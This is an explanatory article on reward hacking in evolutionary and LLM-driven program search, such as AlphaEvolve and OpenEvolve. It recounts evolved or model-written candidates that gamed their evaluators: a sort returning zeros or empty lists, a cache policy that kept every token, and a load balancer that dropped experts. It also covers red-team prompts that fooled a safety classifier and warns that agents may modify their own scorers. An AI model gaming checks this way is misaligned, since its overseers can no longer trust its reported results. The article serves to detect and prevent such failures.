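# Detecting reward hacking and misspecified fitness functions in evolved populations

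## Evolutionary search and the gap between score and goal

Evolutionary search looks for good programs or designs by repeated variation and selection. A computer keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them, scores each copy, and picks the parents of the next round mostly from the high scorers. The method has produced antennas that NASA flew in space and patentable circuit designs (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). In newer systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its unofficial open-source reimplementation OpenEvolve, the candidates are computer programs and a language model writes the altered copies.

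Evolutionary search selects candidates using a fitness function, a rule that turns a candidate's measured behaviour into a number. It has no direct access to what the designer wants. For a legged robot, the number might be the distance it covers before it falls, while the designer wants a stable gait. The two usually go together, but sometimes a candidate earns a high score without achieving the intended goal, which researchers call reward hacking. The search then breeds from that candidate like any other high scorer. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and they think this gap between score and goal is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users.

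### Once round the loop

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a user of AlphaEvolve must supply a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program (typically a naive solution), and an evaluation function that returns scores for any candidate and that AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides the search loop into five stages, which AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share. First, the system picks one or more parents from a database of programs, based on their scores. It then puts the parents' source code into a prompt with the problem description and a request for improvement. A language model replies with a change to the code. The evaluator runs the changed program and computes its score. Finally, the system saves the program and its score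 in the database. A run repeats these stages hundreds or thousands of times.

The designer's wishes affect the loop through the problem statement, which influences what the language model writes, and the score, which determines which programs survive. The basic loop never compares a finished program with the problem statement, so a program that doesn't satisfy it still becomes a parent if it scores well.

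Classical digital evolution works without a problem statement. The algorithm copies a data structure and changes its elements at random, sometimes splicing two parents together (crossover), and only the score guides the search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these random changes with AlphaEvolve's mutations, which respect the syntax of the code and build on the logic of the parent program and on expert advice in the prompt. Random mutation finds loopholes by luck and will rarely find one that needs ten coordinated changes, whereas a language model can write all ten in one edit. But language-model calls are expensive, so the search often tries thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than a conventional local search would, which gives it fewer chances to find a loophole.

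AlphaEvolve recovers much of that volume in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. Each candidate is itself a search program with a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, in which it can try millions of mathematical constructions. It is scored on the best one it finds. The evaluator is therefore exposed to two nested optimisers, and if it has a rare flaw, the inner one may find it by brute force.

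Language models are also taking on a larger role in the loop. A model typically writes each candidate in a single request, but *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each sub-population to a persistent agent that designs and runs experiments on a candidate between evaluations. Ishibashi and colleagues also replace the single request with a coding agent that reads files, runs tests and debugs. They warn that the risk of hacking becomes particularly acute once agents can inspect and modify the system that scores them.

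### Islands and archives

A single population tends to settle early around one good candidate and leave the rest of the search space unexplored. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve counter this with islands, which are separate sub-populations that run the loop independently and occasionally exchange their best programs. Ishibashi and colleagues used OpenEvolve's official settings in their experiments, with five islands of at most five programs each, arranged in a ring. After every 50 completed programs, each island copies its top 10% to its neighbours. When the system picks a parent, it draws from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7 and from the remaining 80% with probability 0.3.

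If the percentages apply island by island, the top fifth of a full island is one program, and about seven in ten new candidates there descend directly from it. When that program is a hack, most new candidates on the island are variations of it. Dividing the population into islands delays the hack's spread but does not prevent it, because migration copies top-scoring programs, including the hack, to other islands. The later discussion of lineages covers how fast it spreads.

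MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced, protects diversity differently. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features of interest. For robots, performance might be speed, and the features might be height, weight and energy use per metre. The algorithm divides each feature into ranges to form a grid of cells. One cell might hold tall, heavy, efficient robots, and another tall, light, efficient ones. The algorithm starts by placing random candidates in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the occupant, and measures the copy's features and performance. The features determine which cell the copy belongs in. If that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, the algorithm puts the copy there and discards any previous occupant. The grid is both the archive and the population. AlphaEvolve's database combines this scheme with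 islands.

In the default version, the algorithm picks cells without regard to score, so a hack gets no more offspring than any other occupant. This gives some protection, but the hack's descendants still replace legitimate candidates with lower scores wherever they land. An archive can therefore look as varied as ever in height and weight while one trick fills more and more of its cells.

### Three kinds of failure

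Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and scores each candidate by counting the adjacent pairs in its output that are in order. A correctly sorted list of five numbers scores 4.

One candidate ignores its input and returns five zeros. Each zero is no larger than the next, so it also scores 4. Another returns the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and scores 999. The evaluator applied the scoring rule correctly, but the rule itself is at fault, which is called misspecification. It ranks these programs level with a real sort or far above it because it does not require the output to contain the numbers from the input.

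Suppose a candidate returns five special objects instead of numbers, built so that any comparison between them comes out true. The rule requires pairs in order, and these objects have no order, but they pass the evaluator's comparison. This is an evaluator exploit, where the score comes from a bug, a missing check or interference with the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues mention a similar case, in which AlphaEvolve candidates got a high score from the evaluation function by returning an unexpected type. Making the evaluation function read-only, as AlphaEvolve does, doesn't prevent this, because the candidate only has to return unexpected values.

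A third candidate contains a table of the right answers for the twenty lists the designer has been using as tests. It looks up each of those lists and returns the right answer, but it cannot do this for any other list. The rule and the evaluator's code may both be fine, but the sample of cases is too narrow. Overfitting to the evaluator means doing well on the cases used for selection and worse on new cases of the same kind. It also happens in real systems. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software scaffold around a coding agent, reports repeatedly finding candidates with the crash distribution of the search cases hard-coded into them.

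Sources differ on whether overfitting counts as reward hacking. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on AI-driven research into computer systems, separates the two, using "reward hacking" only for solutions that exploit loopholes without solving the problem. The lookup table would count as a hack under any sensible definition. But overfitting comes in degrees, and a program that sorts every list but is slightly faster on the twenty familiar ones is still a good sorting program.

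Misspecification is harder to distinguish from an evaluator exploit, because a missing check can lead to either. In the five-zeros example, if the designer had written "the output must be a rearrangement of the input" in the specification but forgotten to code it, the same candidate with the same score would instead be exploiting an incomplete evaluator. A workable test is to ask what the designer would change on seeing the candidate. The problem is misspecification if the designer would rewrite the rule, and an evaluator exploit if the designer would keep the rule and fix only the code that enforces it.

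*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) provides a real case for applying the test. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and an eviction policy decides which entries to keep when there is room for only a fixed number. One evolved policy lacked the final step that cuts its list to the permitted length (the budget), so it evicted nothing, and the evaluator never checked the length. The researchers fixed the evaluator by adding an assertion that the number of kept entries equals the budget. Keeping every entry was an exploit because the budget had always been part of the task. The policy violated the output contract, which is the set of conditions an output must meet before it can be scored.

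The test does not always give a clear answer. Georgiev and colleagues describe evaluators that were supposed to enforce a property everywhere, such as a function being positive, but enforced only a discrete version of it. The rule was right but the code enforced it incompletely, so a candidate that takes advantage of the gap is an exploit. It also resembles overfitting, since the candidate has the property at the points the evaluator checks but not everywhere between them. Sometimes the designer doesn't yet have a settled rule. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and concluded that users typically cannot fully describe their objective at the start, and work it out by experimenting. Such a designer may learn whether the rule was wrong only when a hack turns up.

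Published classifications don't draw this line firmly either. Lehman and colleagues have separate categories for misspecified fitness functions and exploited bugs, but their misspecification category includes a program that got a perfect score by deleting the files with the correct answers. That is clearly an evaluator exploit by the test above. The distinction is still useful because it helps the designer decide which scores to distrust. A gap in enforcement inflates the scores of the candidates that exploited it, while a wrong rule may also have misranked candidates that exploited nothing.

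### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy, a rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action in each state. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

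J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let J₁ be the proxy reward, which the search optimises, and J₂ the true reward. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises J₁ and lowers J₂. This definition requires only two ways of scoring the same set of things, so it applies unchanged to evolved candidates.

Two sorting programs are enough to show the gap between score and goal. Both receive the list 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, and the true reward is the number of input values that end up in their correct place. One program makes a single pass along the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, while the other returns zeros.

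| Candidate | Output | Proxy: adjacent pairs in order | True reward: values in correct place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass of swaps | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Five zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |

Replacing the unfinished sort with the zeros raises the proxy from 3 to 4 and drops the true reward from 3 to 0.

A proxy can leave out part of the goal and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true reward 2). A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe, even though it omits the kitchen, because no plan that scores higher on the proxy has a lower true reward. Roughly, omissions are harmless as long as their combined value is no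 greater than the value of the least valuable thing the proxy includes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no interesting safe proxies exist over the set of all stationary stochastic policies (those with fixed action probabilities). A pair of reward functions is unhackable there only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, so each reward function is like a tilted plane over the space of those frequencies. If two planes tilt in different directions, some direction leads uphill on one and downhill on the other, and a set that includes all stochastic policies has room for a small step in every direction. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, since that set has the same room in it.

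The result reverses for a finite set of policies, which has gaps between its members. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit frequencies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. For example, suppose the true reward ranks three candidates A, B and C from best to worst, while the proxy ranks A first and ties B with C. The proxy no longer distinguishes B from C, but switching to a candidate with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

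A population is finite, with at most 25 programs in the settings above, but the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. The designer may not have picked it, and a proxy that is safe for the current 25 programs may fail on the next one the search produces. The proxy has to be safe for every program the search could reach. The proofs also assume finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so the impossibility result is more of a warning than a proof when applied to program search.

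The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede, and a pair can be hackable without ever being hacked. Suppose the sorting evaluator does require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. The pair is still hackable, because going from 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 raises the number of adjacent pairs in order from 2 to 3 and lowers the number of correctly placed values from 1 to 0. But only a fully sorted list can now get the top score, so a search that reaches that score finds what the designer wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that fits this case better. It starts from a base policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated, and calls the proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025)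 restates this formally and describes it as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. In evolutionary search, the initial program is a natural base. If that program is poor, however, a winner that gets most of its score by hacking would still pass if it did the real task slightly better.

### What the score cannot settle

Both definitions compare the proxy with the true reward, but an analyser, an automated process that looks for signs of hacking, has access only to the proxy. It can read a candidate's score of 4 but not its true reward, because the true rewards in the table above are not stored in any database.

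Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the observed reward as the true reward after it has passed through a corruption function, which may distort it differently in each state. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every pair of true reward R and corruption C has a mirror image in which the true reward is 1 − R and the corruption first flips it back and then applies C. Both pairs produce the same observed rewards in every state, so an agent that learns from those rewards alone cannot tell whether its best-scoring behaviour is excellent or worthless. From this they prove that no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

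Scores alone cannot rule out an evaluator that reports the exact opposite of the truth. People dismiss this possibility because they know something about how the evaluator works. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since it allows every conceivable corruption. Their positive results depend on outside knowledge, for example of a set of states that the designers have made sure are free of corruption, or on richer data than the agent's own observed rewards.

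An analyser of evolved programs is in the same position. More scores from the same evaluator on the same cases will not help it, because a program that solves the task and one that exploits the evaluator can get the same scores. But the analyser usually has other evidence. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that distinguishing new algorithmic structure from overfitting to the evaluator requires inspecting the full record of a run, which they define as including the source code of every candidate, its parents, the prompts and the execution feedback. For the sorting program, reading the code would reveal the five zeros, and testing it on one unfamiliar list would reveal the lookup table, provided the analyser also has a definition of sorting that doesn't depend on the score.

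## When the scoring rule asks for the wrong thing

A misspecified rule is hard to catch by debugging because there is no bug. Somebody has to notice that the winning candidates are not what the designer wanted. In most of the cases below, researchers noticed only after they watched the candidates at work or measured them another way.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from connected blocks, each with a small neural network that drove its joints. He wanted them to find ways of crossing land, such as walking or slithering, and scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a simulated lifetime of ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and reached a high speed by falling over. Some also somersaulted to keep moving for longer.

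A rough calculation shows why height raised the score. When a rigid tower topples about its base, its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the tower's height. Over ten seconds, a 10-metre tower averages about half a metre per second, and a 20-metre tower averages twice that. The rule did not penalise the energy stored in a tall starting position. Growing taller is also a simpler change than evolving limbs and a controller that work together, and Lehman and colleagues think loopholes are often simpler to evolve than the intended behaviour.

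Sims kept speed as the measure but delayed the start of scoring. He first simulated each creature without friction or joint power until its centre of mass stopped sinking. A tall creature would therefore collapse before scoring began, so its height did not raise its score.

Peter Krčah later bred similar creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

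To exclude the towers, Krčah changed the rule to score the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. In the next experiments, some creatures were extremely tall and, by their scores, had improved their jumps nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air. The rule scored the height of the foot, so a longer pole meant a higher score.

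The new rule kept tracking the same block after it had stopped being the lowest. Sims had scored his jumpers by the height of whichever part was lowest at the time, and a pole-vaulter would gain little from that, since its head is near the ground while its foot is up. Krčah wanted the whole body to leave the ground, but both of his rules measured a single point on it. His repair removed the one cheat he had seen, but a creature could still score well without its whole body leaving the ground.

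### What experts leave unwritten

People sometimes leave a requirement out of a scoring rule because it seems too obvious to write down. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that beat two families of designs by a factor of two. Another optimisation method had identified those designs as probably optimal. The evolved system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

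Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. His fitness function was a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert saw that they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. The criterion may have worked for geologists because they only applied it to layouts a geologist would propose. An evolutionary search isn't limited to those layouts, so a rule's good record when people use it is weak evidence that it is safe to optimise.

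*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes that continues the work of Lehman and colleagues, retells a case from electronics. Bird and Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, without giving the search any capacitors, which normally set the rhythm. Their scoring rule rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency near 25 kHz, and steadiness. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The evaluator sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the radio signal looked steady enough over that time. The rule also didn't check where the signal came from.

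### A load balancer that discarded the load

The same thing happens when a language model writes the candidates. *Let the Barbarians In* includes a search for a better way to run mixture-of-experts models, which are language models divided into many sub-networks called experts. Only a few experts process each token (a word or part of a word). The system spreads the experts over several GPUs and keeps extra copies of the heavily used ones. A load balancer sets the number of copies of each expert and assigns them to GPUs.

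The researchers wanted the balancer to spread work evenly across GPUs and to rearrange the experts quickly when demand shifted. Their scoring rule was the equally weighted average of a balance factor and a term that rewarded short running times. The balance factor is the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so perfect balance scores 1.

One program achieved a high balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts. In a model with 256 experts, that would leave about eight in use. A ratio of average load to highest load can reward this because it measures how evenly the work is spread, regardless of the amount. If four GPUs handle 600, 200, 100 and 100 tokens, the average is 250 and the balance factor is 250/600, or 0.42. If a program drops nearly all the work and leaves 10 tokens on each GPU, the factor is 10/10, a perfect 1.

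The researchers corrected this by requiring at least one copy of every expert. Counting the experts without a copy would have exposed the program at once, and it takes almost no compute. The case fits better as a misspecification than as an evaluator exploit, because the stated objectives were balance and running time, and the fix added a requirement they lacked. It is close to the border, though, since anyone in the field would say that a balancer must place all the experts.

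### Rules that are themselves learned models

Some properties, such as whether a response is unsafe or which skills a puzzle requires, can't be defined in code, so designers use a trained model to score them. The scoring rule is then whatever the model outputs, even for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

Rainbow Teaming searches for weaknesses in language models. It uses MAP-Elites to build a varied archive of prompts that lead a target model to give unsafe responses. The first version ran each prompt on the target and defined the prompt's fitness as the probability, according to a classifier, that the response was unsafe.

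Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the mutations produced prompts very unlike normal text. This confused the target, as intended, but it also confused the classifier, which began to label safe responses as unsafe. The search favoured the prompts that caused these mistakes, and the archive filled with attacks that did not work. The evaluator returned exactly the probability that the designers had chosen as their scoring rule, and they fixed the search by choosing a different rule.

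*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) replaces the score with a judge, a language model that compares two candidates and decides which is the more successful attack. This judge is part of the selection process, unlike the judges in later sections, which look for hacks. The paper tests both versions on Llama 2-chat 7B, an openly available chat model. The score-based version pushed the score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to its maximum and then stopped updating its archive. But its attacks did worse than the judge-based version's when GPT-4 assessed them, and its prompts were also of lower quality on inspection. The judge-based version kept improving its prompts even after it had filled its archive with successful ones.

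One reason for the difference may be that a probability cannot go above 1. Once a prompt in the archive scores 0.99, a better prompt has almost no room to beat it, even if the first prompt got its score by fooling the classifier. Comparing prompts directly avoids this ceiling. But the experiment does not show that comparing helped, because only the score-based version optimised Llama Guard's output directly. A comparison-based judge is also a learned model, so a search could find inputs that fool it too, and Samvelyan claims only that it was more resilient.

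In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) encountered a different failure in a search for Python puzzles. Their system, ACES, is "autotelic", meaning that it sets its own targets. Its archive has a cell for each of 21,700 combinations of 20 programming skills. ACES picks a combination and asks a language model, the generator, for a difficult puzzle that needs those skills. A language model then labels the puzzle with the skills it requires, and the label determines its cell.

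In preliminary experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, even when the puzzles did not need them. The labelling model relied on the descriptions, so it put the puzzles in cells for rare combinations of skills. For each new target, ACES shows the generator puzzles from the three nearest occupied cells, and a puzzle alone in a sparse part of the archive will be among the nearest for many targets. The mislabelled puzzles therefore served as examples unusually often, and the generator copied their misleading descriptions.

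Pourcel and colleagues responded by having a language model describe each puzzle in a separate step, with no mention of the target skills. Dharna and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the false claims were comments in the code and the fix was to show the labelling model only the code, without the comments. With either fix, the labelling model no longer receives text that the generator wrote to match the request.

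The false labels inflated the number of occupied cells, which was the measure of diversity. This did not require inflated fitness scores, because ACES measures difficulty separately, by having a language model attempt each puzzle 50 times. The score is 100 times the share of failed attempts, and ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves. An analyser that checks only for suspicious scores would miss this kind of failure.

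The difficulty score also has a loophole, which Pourcel and colleagues point out but did not observe in any puzzle. Every puzzle includes a short program that checks proposed answers, and this program could ignore the answer and accept at random with a probability of 1 in 50. Such a puzzle has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If exactly one attempt succeeds, the puzzle scores 98 out of 100 without posing any problem.

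### Weights and penalties

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, describes two failures that come from the arithmetic of the score. The first affects weighted sums. If the objective is

Obj = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃,

the search may find that S₂ is the easiest term to raise and concentrate on it entirely, ignoring S₁ and S₃. This is likely when the terms have different units. Suppose a designer adds a program's accuracy in per cent to the number of items it processes per second.

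| Program | Accuracy | Items per second | Score with speed weight 1 | Score with speed weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95 | 40 | 135 | 103 |
| Hasty | 50 | 200 | 250 | 90 |
| Very hasty | 50 | 400 | 450 | 130 |

With equal weights, the hasty program scores much higher than the careful one, although it gets half its answers wrong. Google Cloud recommends lowering the weight of the dominant term, which may take two or three trial runs, and calculating the score for a few imagined outcomes beforehand. In this example, any speed weight below about 0.28 puts the careful program ahead. But at a weight of 0.2, doubling the hasty program's speed puts it ahead again. As long as speed has no upper limit, a lower weight only raises the speed a program needs to make up for its wrong answers.

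A bounded term avoids this. In another search from *Let the Barbarians In*, programs reorder database tables so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The score is 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05/(1 + running time), where the hit rate is the share of work reused. The speed term lies between 0 and 0.05, so no gain in speed can make up for a loss of more than about 5.3 percentage points in hit rate.

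Deciding which trade-offs are acceptable can be difficult. The researchers who evolved the load balancer report that they struggled to weigh balance against running time. Their best program cut the running time from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds without changing the balance. All of the improvement came from the running-time term, but this was not a hack, because the balance did not get worse.

The second failure in Google Cloud's list involves soft constraints, which lower a candidate's score without disqualifying it:

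Obj = Score − w × Penalty.

Suppose a candidate gains 10 points by exceeding a limit by 3 units, and the scoring rule subtracts w points for each unit of excess. If w is 2, the candidate loses 6 points but still has a net gain of 4, so selection favours breaking the constraint. The net gain is 10 − 3w, so w must exceed 10/3, or about 3.33, for the violation to lower the candidate's score.

That figure is only right for this candidate. If another gained the same 10 points by exceeding the limit by 1 unit, the weight would have to be above 10, and if it exceeded the limit by only a tenth of a unit, above 100. To deter every violation, the weight must exceed the highest ratio of points gained to units of violation among all the candidates the search could reach, and the designer seldom knows that ratio. If crossing the limit by any amount earns the full gain, no fixed weight is large enough.

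Google Cloud advises increasing the weight substantially and, if the problem persists, stating in the problem description that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. But selection still depends only on the score, so any violating program the model writes still benefits from the violation.

The evaluator can remove the benefit of breaking a rule by rejecting all violators, but this also discards ideas that later programs might use. For this reason, *Let the Barbarians In* recommends giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero. A large fixed penalty removes the benefit while keeping the programs available. If raw scores run from 0 to 100, subtracting 101 from each violator's score puts them all at −1 or lower, below every valid program, and preserves their order.

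### Watching a quantity outside the score

In all these cases, the score rose while something else the designer cared about got worse or failed to improve. Usually the score left that quantity out. Where the penalty was weak, the score included the quantity but gave it too little weight to affect selection.

If the evaluator records such a quantity for each candidate without adding it to the score, an analyser can flag candidates that score higher than their parents but do worse on that quantity. For the jumping creatures, the quantity could be the height of the lowest block at each moment, and for the load balancer, the number of experts with at least one copy. In Rainbow Teaming, it was GPT-4's assessment of the attacks.

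Some of those candidates will be legitimate. In the table-reordering search, the system had found a method by iteration 32 that was faster but grouped the data less accurately. By iteration 72 it had recovered the hit rate while keeping the method efficient, and by iteration 97 it had the final program. Discarding the first method for its worse grouping could have removed a useful ancestor from the search. A drop in the recorded quantity is therefore a reason to examine a candidate rather than discard it automatically, and how large a drop is tolerable depends on the task.

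The check also works only for quantities that somebody thought to record. Nobody would have logged a lens's thickness without first imagining that it might reach 20 metres. Showing a few of the best candidates to an expert, as Schoenauer did, can catch such omissions.

Adding the quantity that exposed a hack to the score is the right repair for a firm requirement, such as one copy of every expert. But the search then optimises that quantity too, so it stops being an independent check. Lehman and colleagues relate such failures to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to maximise it. Pourcel and colleagues kept a second measure of diversity out of their search. It represents each puzzle as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages the distances between puzzles. They used it because the skill labels come from a language model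 and may be inaccurate, especially when the search is optimising them.

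## When programs exploit faults in the evaluator

An evaluator can have the right scoring rule and still produce the wrong score. The simulator may miscalculate, the tests may accept a broken program, the evaluator may not check the output, or the candidate may be able to change the files and code that produce its score. Most of these faults are ordinary bugs with simple fixes, but they are hard to notice because a candidate that triggers one gets a high score, which looks like success.

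### Simulators that miscalculate

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues describe how an incoming aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. The software earned a high score for keeping mechanical stress low on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but the search produced nearly perfect controllers almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

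This made him suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator. Its force calculation could only hold numbers up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero, like a five-digit mileage counter going from 99,999 to 00,000. The simulator could therefore record zero force for a controller that braked with enormous force, which earned the controller a perfect score.

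Comparing the recorded force with the aircraft's motion would have exposed the overflow. If a 20,000 kg aircraft lands at 60 metres per second and stops in 3 seconds, the average force on it must be 20,000 × 60 / 3 = 400,000 newtons, so a recorded force near zero is impossible. This check would work even if the designer had never thought of overflow.

Karl Sims ran into a different numerical fault when he bred his block creatures to swim. His simulator used the Euler method, which advances in short time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The method works well for ordinary movement, but errors can build up when something moves fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

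A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Its energy should stay constant, but the simplest form of the Euler method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is how fast the spring oscillates, in radians per second. At 100 steps per second, a spring with ω = 1 gains about 1% in energy each second. A spring that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1% at every step, so its energy grows 2.7-fold in a second.

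In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the size of a soft robot's body affected how accurately it was simulated. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed these cells back out with an upward force. This made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, added damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

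In both cases the bodies gained energy that their own movements did not supply. If the simulator logs a body's total energy and the work its joints or muscles do, an analyser can flag any candidate whose energy rises by more than that work. Another option is to rerun the candidate with a shorter time step, and a later section covers such tests.

Fixing one fault may lead the search to another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next results, which also had very low energies, broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. As with Schoenauer's geological criterion, a good record with experts did not make the model safe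 to optimise.

### Tests that a broken program can pass

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolution. The user writes tests that a correct program should pass, and GenProg varies the faulty program's code. A candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Lehman and colleagues point out that people write such tests with human programmers in mind, and GenProg sometimes produced "repairs" that no human programmer would have offered.

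When MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no numbers out of order.

Like the evaluator that accepted five zeros, the tests never compared the output with the input. This is better classified as an evaluator exploit than as a misspecification, because the tests were meant to check for correct sorting but did so incompletely.

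In another project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

A designer can find some faults in the evaluator before the search starts by scoring a few trivial programs, such as one that returns nothing, one that returns its input unchanged and one that never finishes. If any of them scores well, the evaluator is missing a check. This takes little computation but finds only the faults that those programs expose.

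### A program that compressed nothing

The earlier example of a policy that kept every entry in a language model's cache comes from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. Its search system, CacheCraft, is built on OpenEvolve. Each candidate policy has one function that scores the importance of every token in the prompt and another that returns the positions of the tokens to keep. At a compression ratio of 0.88, the policy must discard 88% of the tokens, so it can keep 491 from a prompt of 4,096.

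The evaluator measures how well a language model performs on RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long prompts, after the policy compresses the model's cache. With no compression, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 95.7. At a compression ratio of 0.88, the researchers' best policy, FRC, scores 84.6.

The researchers also ran four searches of 500 iterations each from a weaker starting program, to see whether evolution would find the kind of scoring formula that FRC uses. Two of the searches produced policies with a reported score of 95.6. A policy that discards 88% of the tokens should not come within 0.1 points of one that discards none, so the researchers checked which tokens the two policies had kept and found that both had kept all of them.

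The fault was in the function that returns the positions. It called a library routine that moves the most important positions to the end of the list, and it should then have discarded the rest. For example, if a prompt has five tokens, the budget is two, and tokens 2 and 5 are the most important, the routine might return 3, 1, 4, 5, 2, and the function should keep only 5, 2. A mutation had removed that last step, so the function returned all five positions.

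The program ran without errors, and every position it returned existed. The surrounding code kept every position the program listed and did not check that it stayed within the budget. The budget made the task difficult because discarding tokens usually makes the model less accurate.

Besides making the evaluator check the length, the researchers restored the cut in both programs and ran them again on the full benchmark:

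| Policy | Score at a compression ratio of 0.88 |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| FRC | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV (designed by hand) | 69.2 |
| First hack, corrected | 68.2 |
| SnapKV (designed by hand) | 67.2 |
| ExpectedAttention (designed by hand) | 42.2 |
| Second hack, corrected | 27.0 |

Both policies had scored 95.6, but their actual performance differed by 41 points. One was about as good as existing methods, and the other was worse than all of them. When a policy keeps every token, its importance scores have no effect on the result, so the evaluator gave good and bad formulas the same score.

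The full output contract requires these policies to return exactly as many positions as the budget specifies, with no duplicates and none outside the prompt. CacheCraft now checks all three conditions at every stage of evaluation. It treats a violation as invalid output rather than low quality, so high accuracy cannot make up for it.

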